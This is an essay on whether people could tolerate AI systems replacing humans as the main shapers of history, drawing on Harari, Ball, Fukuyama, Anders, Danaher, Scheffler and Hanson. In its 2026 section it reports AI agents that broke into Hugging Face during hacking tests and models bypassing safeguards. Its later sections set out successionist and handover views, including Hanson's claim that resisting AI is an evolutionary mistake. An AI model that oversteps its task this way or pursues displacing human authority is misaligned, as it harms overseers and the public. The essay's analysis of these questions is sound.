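# Whether humans can tolerate no longer being the main shapers of history

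## What it would mean for humans to stop being the main shapers of history

In a 2023 essay for The Economist, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that artificial intelligence could end human history: "Not the end of history, just the end of its human-dominated part" (reprinted in MindBlog's *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history*, 2023). People would still be alive, and there would still be laws, wars and new religions, but something other than people would do most to decide which ones. Could people tolerate living in such a world, individually or as societies? Those who argue about this often mean different things by "no longer the main shapers" and by "tolerate".

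Harari bases his argument on language. He takes history to be the interaction between biology and culture: people need food and sex, and they make laws and religions that govern how they get them. They make this culture out of language. Human rights, gods and money exist because people told stories and wrote laws about them, and a banknote holds its value only as long as people believe what bankers and finance ministers tell them. AI can make up such stories, whereas a printing press or a radio could only spread them. In *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk to a conference in April 2023, Harari (2023) said that people, who have always lived inside the imaginings of other humans, may come to live inside those of an "alien intelligence". He thought this could happen without robots or conscious machines. In 2023 he saw no evidence that AI had feelings, and he thought it still poor at getting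 about in the physical world.

Harari moves between two claims. In April he was talking mostly about authorship, or who makes up the stories. By September he was talking about power. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reported that he asked a London audience to imagine an alien species arriving in five years. The aliens might be nice and might cure cancer, he said, "but they will take our power to control the world from us". People could lose authorship and still hold power, for example if a parliament went on passing every law while AI systems composed the arguments that persuaded members and voters. A definition of shaping history that covers both authorship and power therefore has to be based on effects.

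### Primacy and control

Human primacy is the condition in which humans collectively have more effect on world affairs than any other kind of agent, even though nobody is in overall control. Dean Ball, who is head of strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, stressed that nobody is in overall control in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026 (the date comes from a critical review, The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*). He later published the lecture in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It argues against what he calls the silent consensus, the belief that humans will inevitably forfeit their primacy once there is superintelligence. He thinks this belief is common among people who work on AI but seldom spoken aloud. Superintelligence here means an AI system far more capable than any human at almost all intellectual work.

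Ball expects the objection that humans do not control the world now and so have nothing to forfeit. He agrees that there is no "we" who decides where the world goes, and had argued as much in an earlier piece, from which the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes the line "History does not unfold by show of hands." But he does not find this reassuring, because no other animal seriously competes with humans for resources, and humans are collectively "the Earth's prime actor" whether or not anyone directs them.

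Ball seems plainly right that the objection fails. Climate change illustrates how humans can have primacy without control. Humans are warming the planet, though nobody set out to do so and no assembly has managed to stop it by resolving to. Because primacy is relative, people could also lose it without becoming any weaker than they are today if AI systems became much stronger, just as a town's largest employer drops to second place when a larger one moves in.

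The loss doesn't require malice, either. Ball asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, all better than people can, even with AI's help. Human managers now only slow the company down, so its owners have good reason to hand control to the AI systems, and so do the owners of every competitor. Each decision is sensible by itself, but together they could leave people with little authority over the economy, even though nobody had voted for that and no machine had rebelled.

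Two cases strain the definition. One is the AI system that acts on human instructions. A minister who carries out a king's orders adds to the king's effect on affairs, and presumably an obedient machine does the same for its owners, however little work the owners do. A rough test is to ask what would happen if people wanted something else. If the AI systems would then do something else, humans still have primacy. If the systems would carry on regardless, or would talk people out of wanting it, humans have lost it. (The second possibility is the one that troubled Harari.)

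The other case is oligarchy, in which a small number of people hold extraordinary power and wealth and the rest have next to none. Ball includes it among the forms the loss might take, but it probably doesn't fit the definition above. If those few people really do direct the machines, humans still have more effect on the world than any other kind of agent. Most people have lost out to other people, which is an old and separate complaint.

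### Four things people could lose

People tend to group different fears about AI together. The Fortune article that reported Harari's example of the aliens had a headline about AI wiping out humanity, although the aliens in the example cure cancer. It helps to distinguish survival, material welfare, personal control and collective standing. Personal control is a person's ability to affect the course of their own life. Collective standing is the rank and influence of a group they belong to, here humanity as a whole.

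If humans go extinct, they also lose their welfare, personal control and standing. Those three are much less closely linked to one another. A dictator can take personal control away from his subjects, but humanity remains the planet's main actor because the dictator is human too. A famine destroys welfare without changing humanity's standing. *Reason v. Rule*, an essay in Unpopular Front, says AI is unlikely to destroy the species and warns instead of "mass dehumanization", apparently meaning that fixed procedure will crowd out practical judgment. This could happen even to people who are well fed. It sounds closer to a loss of personal control than of standing, though the essay doesn't use either term.

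Ball compares the future to a car in which people are passengers. They ride in more comfort than anyone today can dream of but have no say over where the car is going. The comparison separates welfare from leadership well enough, but it is unclear how much control the passengers keep over their own lives. Ball adds that any work they did would be largely ritual or play-acting.

A schoolteacher some decades from now could be healthy, better off than her parents were, and free to choose her career, where she lives and with whom. She could vote for a town council that still decides local matters, such as what happens to the swimming pool. Meanwhile, AI systems could direct nearly all scientific research, settle disputes between states, and determine how fast the world economy grows and towards what. They might do this well and consult people, but humans could not change the course of the century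 even if everyone alive wanted to. The teacher would still have survival, material welfare and personal control, but humanity would have lost its collective standing as the main shaper of history.

She may have kept less than this suggests. The careers she chose from and the money for the pool both depend on decisions that AI systems made elsewhere. She has her freedoms only as long as the systems leave them to her, and if they stopped doing so, neither she nor anyone else could do much about it. This gives even a person who doesn't value standing for its own sake a reason to worry about losing it. Still, she hasn't lost her freedoms just because they could be taken away. Many people today are in roughly the same position with governments and markets they have no hope of influencing.

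The teacher's case is the hard one, because people would obviously mind extinction or poverty. Harari said that people would be "terrified" to hear that kindly aliens were on their way to take over, and he is probably right about how they would first react. But their terror would be poor evidence of how the teacher would feel, since she has never known anything else.

### Three senses of "tolerate"

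Tolerating a condition can mean enduring it without lasting harm. It can also mean putting up with it politically, without revolting, sabotaging the machines or voting for candidates who promise to switch them off. Or it can mean endorsing it after considering the alternatives. Rates of depression would help show whether people were enduring the teacher's world, and elections and strikes whether they were putting up with it, but neither would settle whether they endorsed it.

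People can endure something without endorsing it. Someone who lives for forty years under a government he considers illegitimate may sleep soundly, bring up children and pay his taxes, yet still say that it has no right to rule. He tolerates the government in two of the senses but not in the third. Conversely, an athlete may be sure that it is right to retire and then break down within a year. People also often put up for decades with work that is ruining their health.

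A similar division exists among the people Ball describes. He writes in Hyperdimensional that, of those willing to voice the silent consensus, some think a world without human primacy would be good, while others are merely resigned to it. So the consensus, if it exists, is only about what will happen. Elon Musk's remark that in the long term "AI's gonna be in charge", quoted in Wisdom of Crowds' *Remainder Humanism*, is also a forecast and does not make clear whether he is pleased. Resignation can also turn into something that looks like approval. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person came to hold it because the alternatives were out of reach, and they disagree about how much weight such an endorsement should carry.

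### Why the question became practical in 2026

Harari guessed in 2023 that people had five, ten or perhaps thirty years before AI moved them into a secondary role. Three events in 2026 made that prospect look less remote. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and called the break-in an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. On 17 September a rival company, Anthropic, announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1 percent in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). "Leads" means that Claude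 does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and Claude did the rating itself. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and credited most of the speed-up to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot easily verify these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. None of these events amounts to a loss of human primacy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's finding that AI could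 not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself. People can also still limit what AI does. After the break-in, several American banks restricted what their own agents may reach, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026).

### Five views

The Hindustan Times reported that in November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the companies building AI systems, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Russell assumes that people should want to retain it. Some people disagree, and some who agree don't think people would suffer much if they lost it.

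Some hold that people could not bear the loss, because they cannot live well without a part in shaping their future. On this view, even the teacher's comfortable world would do them lasting harm. Others hold that people would adjust, since most have always lived with history that others made.

There are three positions on what to do about this. Ball and others say that humans must keep the lead. A second camp believes that humans and AI can share influence. A third would have AI lead or replace humans. Some in this camp favour a handover, in which humans survive but deliberately transfer authority over humanity's direction to AI systems. Others accept successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. Believing that humans could or could not bear the loss does not commit anyone to one of these positions. A person might be confident that his grandchildren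 would adjust and still think it shameful to ask them to.

Much of the disagreement is about what people need. The teacher has personal control and ought to be fine if that is all she needs, but she may not be if people also need to belong to a species that matters in the world, and telling her how well things are going will not help much. Another dispute is over how much influence ordinary people have now, since nobody can miss influence they never had. Those who hope to share influence must also show that sharing is stable and would not lead to gradual disempowerment, which is the loss of human influence through many separate decisions to delegate, as in Ball's company. People also disagree about whether it matters who leads if the results are good, and no experiment will resolve that. If people who had grown up in the teacher's world said they were content with it, some would take that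 as consent, and others would question whether they had ever had the chance to want anything else.

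## The view that people cannot live well without shaping their future

The schoolteacher who lives under AI leadership has her health, her friends and a say over the swimming pool. Some writers think this is not enough for her, but few of them claim that she would be miserable. Some expect people in her position to revolt, which would mean that they could not tolerate the loss politically. Others fear that people would not revolt, because they would have stopped minding. These writers would object that the loss had degraded people, even though they could endure it very well.

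### The struggle for recognition

The oldest form of this argument is about recognition, which a person has when others acknowledge that he or she counts. It began with the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Alexandre Kojève revived it in lectures in Paris in the 1930s, and the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularized it after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992) retells Hegel's story, much as Kojève understood it, to explain why human societies change at all.

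People want food and shelter, as animals do, but they also want other people to acknowledge their worth. Hegel imagines two men at the beginning of history who fight to the death only for this acknowledgment. By risking his life for something of no biological use, a man shows that he is more than an animal. One of them eventually gives in out of fear and becomes the slave, and the other becomes his master.

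Neither the master nor the slave gets the recognition he wanted. The slave gets none, because the master treats him as a tool. The master gets it only from a man he doesn't respect. Fukuyama compares the slave's recognition of the master to the greeting of a dog that also wags its tail at burglars, and to the cheers of a crowd that a dictator has bused into a stadium.

History moves on because the slave works. He turns raw materials into things he has first imagined, invents tools, and learns that he can change the world and himself. He forms an idea of freedom long before he has any. Christianity teaches him that all people are equal before God but promises him freedom only in heaven, and the French Revolution establishes that freedom on earth. Citizens now recognise one another as equals, and the state recognises them by granting them rights. Hegel thought history ended there, in the sense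 that events would continue but nobody could improve on the principle.

In the company Dean Ball imagines, AI systems do the research and run the factories, which puts the human owners in the position of Hegel's master. They consume what others make and do none of the work that taught the slave everything he knew. Kojève remarked that one can kill the master but cannot educate him. The owners also couldn't get much recognition from their machines, because praise from a system trained to give it would be worth about as much as the dog's greeting. Nobody knows whether an AI system could have the slave's sense of his own worth, but the comparison between the owners and the master doesn't depend on that.

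### The last man, and why he might rebel

Kojève accepted that history had ended. He saw man as the creature that struggles for recognition and works to master nature, so he concluded that "Man properly so-called" disappears once he has succeeded at both, and the species lives on as a contented animal. Fukuyama compares this animal to a dog that sleeps in the sun all day and never worries that its career has stagnated or that people are mistreating dogs in some distant country. Kojève thought that great art and philosophy would also end, because there would be nothing new to say about the human situation. He seems to have taken this calmly. Fukuyama notes that he spent the rest of his working life in the bureaucracy that was building the European Community.

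Friedrich Nietzsche was disgusted by much the same kind of person, whom he called the last man. The last man has given up any belief in his own superior worth in exchange for comfort and safety. When Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra warns a crowd about him, the crowd shouts to be turned into last men.

The crowd's answer shows how odd Nietzsche's complaint is. The last man is healthy and happy, makes no trouble for the government, and would endorse his way of life if asked. He tolerates his condition in every sense of the word. Nietzsche objects that the last man can no longer want anything difficult, or feel ashamed of not wanting it. A survey showing that people are content could not refute this objection, but only someone who already ranks striving above happiness has a reason to accept it. Nietzsche also hoped for a morality that would favour the strong and encourage a certain cruelty.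 Fukuyama rejects that morality but thinks Nietzsche's account of human psychology is largely right.

Fukuyama's account starts from Plato, who divided the soul into desire, reason and thymos, the part that makes people angry when others value them less than they value themselves. Fukuyama distinguishes two forms of thymos: isothymia, the desire to be recognised as other people's equal, and megalothymia, the desire to be recognised as their superior. Equal rights satisfy isothymia fairly well but do little for megalothymia. He predicts that people "will rebel" at being interchangeable members of a comfortable world state. He expects them to find a life of consumption boring and to want to risk their lives even if there are no wars left to fight. In his view, the Chinese students who stood up to tanks in 1989 were among the freest and most human of beings while they did so, and had they won,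 they would have gained comforts such as dishwashers but never been as free again.

Fukuyama did not think a revolt was inevitable, because liberal democracies give ambitious people outlets. The most important is business, which lets a founder risk his fortune and reputation to prove himself better than his rivals. It also keeps him busy and away from politics and the army. This part of the argument looks stronger now than in 1992. If AI systems ran firms better than any human could, founding one would prove very little about the founder, and ambitious people would have to look for glory elsewhere, some of them perhaps in sabotage or war.

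Fukuyama's argument is mainly about people with an unusually strong need to be superior. A small number of them could bring down a government, so he may well be right that a comfortable society would be unstable. But that wouldn't mean most people would find such a society hard to live in.

### Recognition without power over history

The main objection is that other people can give recognition without having any power over history. The teacher's pupils can be grateful to her, her friends can admire her, and her town can name the pool after her.

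Fukuyama himself supplies some of the best material for the objection. He says that people value praise most when it comes freely from someone they respect, and a cleverer machine gives the teacher no reason to respect her colleagues less. He also traces the modern idea of equal dignity to the Christian belief that everyone can choose between right and wrong. He points out that Martin Luther King hoped people would judge his children by their character and said nothing about talent. An awkward orphan and a brilliant physicist are equals in their ability to make moral choices. If the physicist's intelligence doesn't lower the orphan's dignity, it is hard to see why a machine's should. Even megalothymia may survive, since sprinters want to beat other sprinters and don't care that a motorcycle is faster.

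The objection seems to succeed against the claim that people who lost primacy would go unrecognised, but it is weaker against another part of Hegel's story. The liberal state recognises its citizens partly by letting them help decide the most important public questions, so that, as Fukuyama puts it, everyone has some share in the role of master. The teacher helps decide about the pool, but nobody needs her agreement, or any other person's, on war, science or the direction of the economy. If the AI systems consult her on these, they do it as a considerate parent consults a child. Fukuyama thinks people demand democracy because they want governments to treat them as adults. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, who feared in the nineteenth century that democratic citizens would come under "an immense and tutelary power", mild and provident, that would look after their pleasures and keep them in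 perpetual childhood. This is closer to the teacher's world than anything in Hegel, even if everyone in that world is happy.

One might reply that people already have hardly any share in shaping the future. A single vote almost never changes a national election, and Fukuyama, following Tocqueville, concedes that a citizen of a country as large as the United States may feel powerless over events. Yet people without the vote have fought hard to get it. Fukuyama says that black Americans and women valued it less as a way to protect their incomes than as a symbol of their equal worth. But the vote could symbolise this because voters together chose the government. If they chose nothing important, the vote might come to seem like a mere courtesy, although people might still value it, as they have valued other ceremonies that decide nothing.

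### Shame before one's own machines

A person whose neighbours respect her may still feel inferior to a machine. In 1942, the German philosopher Günther Anders, then living in exile in California, visited a museum of technology with a companion. As soon as one of the complicated machines started working, the companion lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. In a diary entry quoted in Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, Anders wrote that he thought his companion was ashamed of his hands because they were heavy, graceless and obsolete compared with the machines.

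Günther Anders argued that people had once been proud of what they made, but now compared themselves with it and came off worse. He called this feeling Promethean shame, after the Titan who gave humans fire, and built the first volume of *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) partly on the idea. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* describes the result as a change of hierarchy in how humans understand themselves, which is clearly relevant to AI.

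He also made a larger claim, most plainly in the second volume (1980), that technology had become the subject of history. Human beings were now only "co-historical", meaning that they went along with a history that was no longer theirs. His main example was nuclear weapons, which had made it possible for the first time for humanity to destroy itself completely, as Public Discourse (2026) notes in a review of the recent English translation. People had built ever more powerful means to their ends, until the means set the conditions under which everyone had to live. At the height of its power over nature, humanity was both "titan and dwarf", a phrase that Political Theology Network's *Promethean Speculations* takes from him, since a few people could destroy the world and most could do nothing about it. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) infers that if action has passed from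 people to the things they make, the only real act left to them is to go on strike.

If Anders was right, humans lost their role as the main shapers of history long before anyone built a capable AI system, and they have gone on living since. That would be fairly good evidence that people can endure the loss. A follower of his could reply that people are already worse for it and can no longer notice, but that argument has the same problem as Nietzsche's.

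Anders was probably wrong about the bomb, however. A warhead has no aims, and it sits in its silo until people decide to launch it or take it apart. If enough people wanted a different outcome, it would happen. Anders saw that nobody was in overall control, but humans can lack control and still have primacy. His description fits an AI system that sets its own goals and allocates capital much better than anything he could have seen in a museum in 1942.

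The evidence for this shame is thin, since it starts from one man's apparent shame about his hands. Fukuyama says that people feel shame when they fail to live up to their own sense of their worth. On that account, the companion would be ashamed only if he had prided himself on precision. Few people are ashamed that a crane is stronger than they are. Intelligence may be a more sensitive matter, because many people take pride in it. Philosophers perhaps do so more than most, so their predictions about how everyone else will feel may reflect their own pride.

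### People who are looked after but do not act

John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law and technology, bases his case on moral agency rather than pride or glory. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, Danaher (2017) defines a moral agent as a being that can understand moral rules, act on them and take responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe duties, and who can be harmed or benefited, but who does not set and pursue moral goals of its own. Babies and dogs are moral patients, while adults are both agents and patients.

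Danaher treats agency as something that can waste away without use, like a muscle, while philosophers usually treat it as something a being either has or lacks. He accepts that robots cannot take away people's status as moral agents, but he fears that people will have less and less need or desire to act as agents, and will live more like moral patients. He argues that whatever suppresses moral agency threatens some of the basic values of liberal civilisation, and that current trends in AI and robotics are likely to suppress it.

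He gives three reasons for the first step. The ethical tradition that began with the ancient Greeks holds that living well means exercising virtues such as courage and honesty, which only an agent can do. Liberal states justify their citizens' rights on the grounds that citizens can run their own lives. And much of what people call moral progress, including the emancipation of slaves and women, was a fight for recognition as agents.

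The second step depends on how far automation spreads. An ordinary car extends what a driver can do, but a self-driving car replaces the driver. Danaher accepts this loss on its own, because people who give up driving can exercise their agency elsewhere, and may have more time to do so. He worries about people losing all the main areas in which they exercise it at once. Work is one, and a basic income would not replace it, because people would receive a benefit instead of producing something of value. Government is another. An official who denies someone welfare because an algorithm has flagged a possible fraud, and who cannot understand or challenge how the algorithm reached that result, is in Danaher's words little more than a "rubber stamp". (The person who supervises Claude while it "leads" a research task at Anthropic may do much more, but the percentage the company published does not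 show how much.) That leaves private life, where people could still look for love, keep fit and make art, though Danaher says they have begun to let algorithms find their partners and motivate them to exercise.

This last part is the weakest. Someone who meets her husband through a dating service still has to decide whether to marry him, and then has to live with him. The philosopher Berman Chan presses this objection in a short reply, *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity* (2020). He says that Danaher needs to support two assumptions, that AI will not simply destroy people and that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on it too much in their personal lives. The first can be granted here, since the teacher's world is friendly by design. The second matters a great deal. Danaher mentions psychological biases that encourage people to hand over decisions,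 but he does not show that most people would hand over nearly all of them.

People can also be moral agents without leading the world. A medieval peasant had almost no influence on the course of history, but he could keep a promise or cheat his brother, and he was answerable for what he did. The teacher can be just as much of a moral agent in her classroom. Danaher's argument therefore gives people a reason to fear AI that takes over their daily decisions, whoever leads the world. It gives them a reason to fear the loss of primacy only if that loss tends to lead to AI making their daily decisions too. It might, since an AI system that can run an economy can presumably also plan a lesson, and a teacher who merely delivered its lessons would be close to Danaher's official. But she and her town could refuse to use it for that, as long as they still had some personal control.

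### Scheffler's asteroid

People also care about what happens after they are dead, and the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks this matters far more to them than they realise. In *The Afterlife*, the Berkeley lectures that became the core of his book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) used "afterlife" to mean the fact that other people will go on living after one's own death.

Scheffler asks his audience to suppose that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. He expects that hardly anyone would be indifferent to this, and that many projects would come to seem pointless. A cure for cancer, for example, may take decades to find and would benefit people for generations, but the asteroid would cut short both the research and the benefits. Building a bridge, reforming a parliament, keeping up a tradition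 and having children would all lose some of their appeal. Yet people do these things cheerfully now, even though they know they will die. He concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to people than their own.

Since the asteroid kills everyone's friends and children, grief for them might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turns to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. No one dies early, but humanity is dying out. In the novel people sink into apathy, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up their interest in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details. He claims only that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. He adds that having robots to nurse the last generation in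 old age would not make the prospect acceptable. He thinks relief from pain would still matter, as would friendship, probably, and perhaps games.

Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, objected that people would go on caring about whatever they valued for its own sake. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, argues that value and meaning could survive both disasters. Scheffler says he is speculating, and his most detailed evidence is a novel. Even if he is right, it is unclear how much of his argument still applies if humans continue but do not lead.

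Taken literally, Scheffler's argument gives this view little support, because both of his cases remove future people, and a world that people no longer shape could still be full of them. Parents would still have their reasons for having children, and novelists would still have readers. In Scheffler's asteroid case, a cancer researcher's work is pointless because there will soon be no patients. If AI systems do the research instead, the patients get their cure, perhaps sooner than she could have given it to them. If they were all she cared about, she should be delighted, since she loses only her own part in the work. That loss is a real worry, but a different one from Scheffler's. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes weekly fits of dread at the thought that everyone may lose their job, and wonders whether automation would permanently take some value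 out of human life.

Scheffler's reason for thinking the future matters gives the view slightly more support. He says that people want a personal relation to the future, and would like the world after their death to resemble a party they had to leave early and not "a gathering of strangers". If AI systems changed the world quickly enough, people might find it as strange as one with no humans in it. In a commentary published by IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher takes Scheffler's afterlife to require conditions roughly like today's, and the teacher's world might not meet that requirement. Scheffler writes of human beings, but Danaher deliberately widens the definition to "human-like beings", and argues elsewhere that artificial offspring could supply the afterlife people need. Scheffler is more doubtful. In a footnote, he considers a new species of nonhuman persons that appears just as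 humans vanish, and he thinks it would be some consolation but not as good as human survival. He also says that people want humanity to go on even though its values will change in ways they would not welcome. If so, they can bear to have very little control over its future.

Scheffler comes closest to the question of leadership when he says that to value something is to lay claim to the future. People who value something take it on themselves to judge how events ought to turn out, and they don't accept that the passage of time determines what is important. They can have this authority to judge without the power to get their way, which the dead have never had and the living have rarely had much of. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that the afterlife conjecture is less closely tied to Scheffler's account of valuing than Scheffler supposes. This seems to weaken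 further any argument from "humanity must continue" to "humanity must lead", because such an argument has to rely on that account.

Scheffler considers another objection, which applies directly to the teacher. People in the infertile world might despair only because they grew up expecting humanity to go on, and a generation that had always known it was the last might accept this as calmly as people now accept their own mortality. He doubts it, and thinks such a generation would lack confidence in its activities from the start. That seems right for the cancer researcher, because no upbringing could give her patients to cure. It is much less clear for someone who grows up without a part in steering history, because people can grow up without wanting a role that nobody they know has ever had.

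## The view that people would adjust

Nearly everyone who has ever lived grew up with no part in shaping history. A farmer in fourteenth-century Burgundy grew barley, married, lost several children, and heard about wars mostly when soldiers arrived. If a machine had been directing Christendom in place of the pope and the kings, he might not have noticed. The schoolteacher has no more influence over history than he had, but she is far better off in almost every other respect, so if he could bear it, presumably she can too.

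Technology has not obviously given ordinary people a larger part in shaping history. C. S. Lewis, in a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *On the abolition of man*, thought that the complete conquest of nature would mean a few hundred people ruling billions. Lewis meant this as a warning, but it also supports the case that people would adjust. If he was right, the billions would already have lost their say to other people, and they would lose nothing more if a machine later displaced the few hundred.

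Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the point from individuals to the species. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, slavery and disease should spread. He argues that as long as societies compete with one another, no generation really gets to choose the future, so it is unclear what losing control of it would mean. He says people in the film *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulated world, may have no less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives. Garfinkel thinks losing control over one's own life is a clearer thing to worry about.

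One reply is that the farmer belonged to the species that led, and the teacher does not. Garfinkel's examples don't count against this, since humans did the farming, built the states and kept the slaves. This kind of belonging matters to people. Millions of people were proud of the moon landing even though their only contribution was paying taxes.

I doubt the farmer felt any such pride, though. He would have said that God directed history and that kings were at best God's instruments. For much of the past, most people believed that a mind far greater than theirs decided what happened, and many of them both endured this and endorsed it. This seems to me stronger support for the adjustment view than the farmer's lack of influence, since it shows that people can live well while believing that humans are not in charge. But the farmer also believed that this greater mind cared what became of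 him, heard his prayers and would judge his soul. That belief gave him a great deal of recognition, whereas the teacher can't assume that the history AI systems are making is about her at all.

The philosopher Agnes Callard raises a different difficulty for anyone who thinks that an ordinary life gets its meaning from the species. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Future Generations*, a conversation about Scheffler, she points out that humanity will certainly have a last generation. If people need successors for their lives to have meaning, that generation's lives have none. The generation before it was working for people whose lives were meaningless, and so on back to the present. She says this "suggests that humanity is a pyramid scheme". The same regress applies if a life has meaning only when humans go on leading after it, because they won't lead forever, with or without AI. It doesn't apply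 to someone who only wants humans to lead during his own lifetime, but in the teacher's case humans have already stopped leading.

### Losing the future to one's descendants

Callard's partner in that conversation was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993. He makes the most developed version of the argument that people have already lost what they fear losing. In a blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he starts by assuming that humans are culturally very plastic, that their cultures have changed greatly over the last hundred thousand years at a rate that roughly tracks technological and economic change, and that this rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

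If all three are true, people's descendants will soon hold values that people today would dislike, even if nobody builds another AI system. They will be "unaligned", AI researchers' word for systems whose aims differ from their makers'. They will also be more powerful than their elders, and if change is fast enough, the two will be alive at the same time and in conflict. Hanson asks why it should matter so much whether these descendants come from metal and mathematics or from sex and parenting. He adds that most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming.

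Hanson offers that last remark as a reason not to let frightened people stop AI. It is also evidence that people would adjust, since later generations live quite happily with changes their ancestors would have voted down. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith explains why this evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson likes to ask whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to keep the future Greek. Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad of the process that produced their own values, and that this would be true even of a generation that wanted to maximise suffering. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone could convince him that slavery was wrong. But Hanson denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values change. If he is right, the Greeks would be horrified even on reflection,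 and people today should expect to be horrified by their own descendants. Carlsmith thinks this would be a reason to exert more control over the future, although he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about trying.

We therefore can't tell from the teacher's contentment whether her grandparents made a mistake. But it would show that she could endure the world they left her, which is all the adjustment view strictly requires.

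Human values also may not be able to drift as far as Hanson supposes. In a debate that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that people's instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as wanting to be happy, stays much the same. Hanson answered that the ancients didn't care much about happiness. Grace also suspected that biology limits what humans can value, whereas an AI system could value anything. If she is right, losing the future to one's grandchildren differs from losing it to machines. However strange their customs, the grandchildren will need sleep and company, and they will not willingly build a world that no human could stand.

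*Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016) raises a further problem for the argument from ordinary lives. Hanson compares influencing the distant future to standing in a river and trying to affect someone miles downstream. A splash or a new rock makes no difference by the time the water reaches the sea. Likewise, if someone opens one more sandwich shop, another may soon close, leaving the city with as many as before. The method that has worked for billions of years is having offspring who have their own offspring. The more of the world that creatures like you fill, the more the rest of it adjusts to suit them.

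On this account, the Burgundian farmer did help to shape history. He and millions of others raised children, and the world slowly came to suit creatures like them. If AI systems multiplied much faster than people, the world would come to suit AI systems instead, and ordinary parents would lose the one form of long-run influence they had always shared.

Hanson can avoid this conclusion only by counting the machines as family, which he does in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He says that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years, so a person's "genes" now consist mostly of culture. Developers are giving AI systems tendencies to value friendship, music, law and liberty, and those systems will pass these tendencies on to the systems they help to build. He concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that people who fight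 them are making "a huge evolutionary mistake". But people don't have to want what natural selection favours, and many use contraception, for example. The teacher may also have a daughter who can have no part in history, and being related, in a sense, to AIs as well might not comfort the teacher much.

In his 2016 essay, Hanson describes how people might live after such a change. He expects the first machines to take over most work to be "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains. A typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a person, there would soon be trillions of them, and their economy would double every month or faster. Ordinary humans would own most of the land outside the em cities and retire comfortably on their investments. He hopes the ems would leave them alone, "just as we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff".

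The comparison with retirement is fairly reassuring, since many people look forward to retiring. It is more reassuring for people with savings, and Hanson says of a robot economy generally that people without assets, insurance or charity could starve. Real retirees also have votes, and children who would object if someone robbed them. Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives would keep protecting people once AI systems held most of the hard power. This objection concerns whether the comfortable world would last, and leaves open whether people could be happy in it while it did.

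### Three earlier demotions, and perhaps a fourth

Humanity has already had to give up several flattering beliefs about itself, and it seems no worse off. Sigmund Freud drew up the best-known list in *A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis* (1917). He said that science had dealt three blows to human self-love: Copernicus showed that the earth was not the centre of the universe, Darwin showed that humans were animals, and psychoanalysis showed that the conscious self was not master in its own house, because much of the mind is unconscious. Freud was trying to explain why people resisted his theory, and it suited him to conclude that they did so for the same reason they had resisted Copernicus and Darwin.

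Alan Turing foresaw a further blow in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a human in conversation. He described a "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. Turing suspected that intellectuals felt this most, because they value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument too insubstantial to need refuting. He wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, and that perhaps people should look for it in the transmigration of souls.

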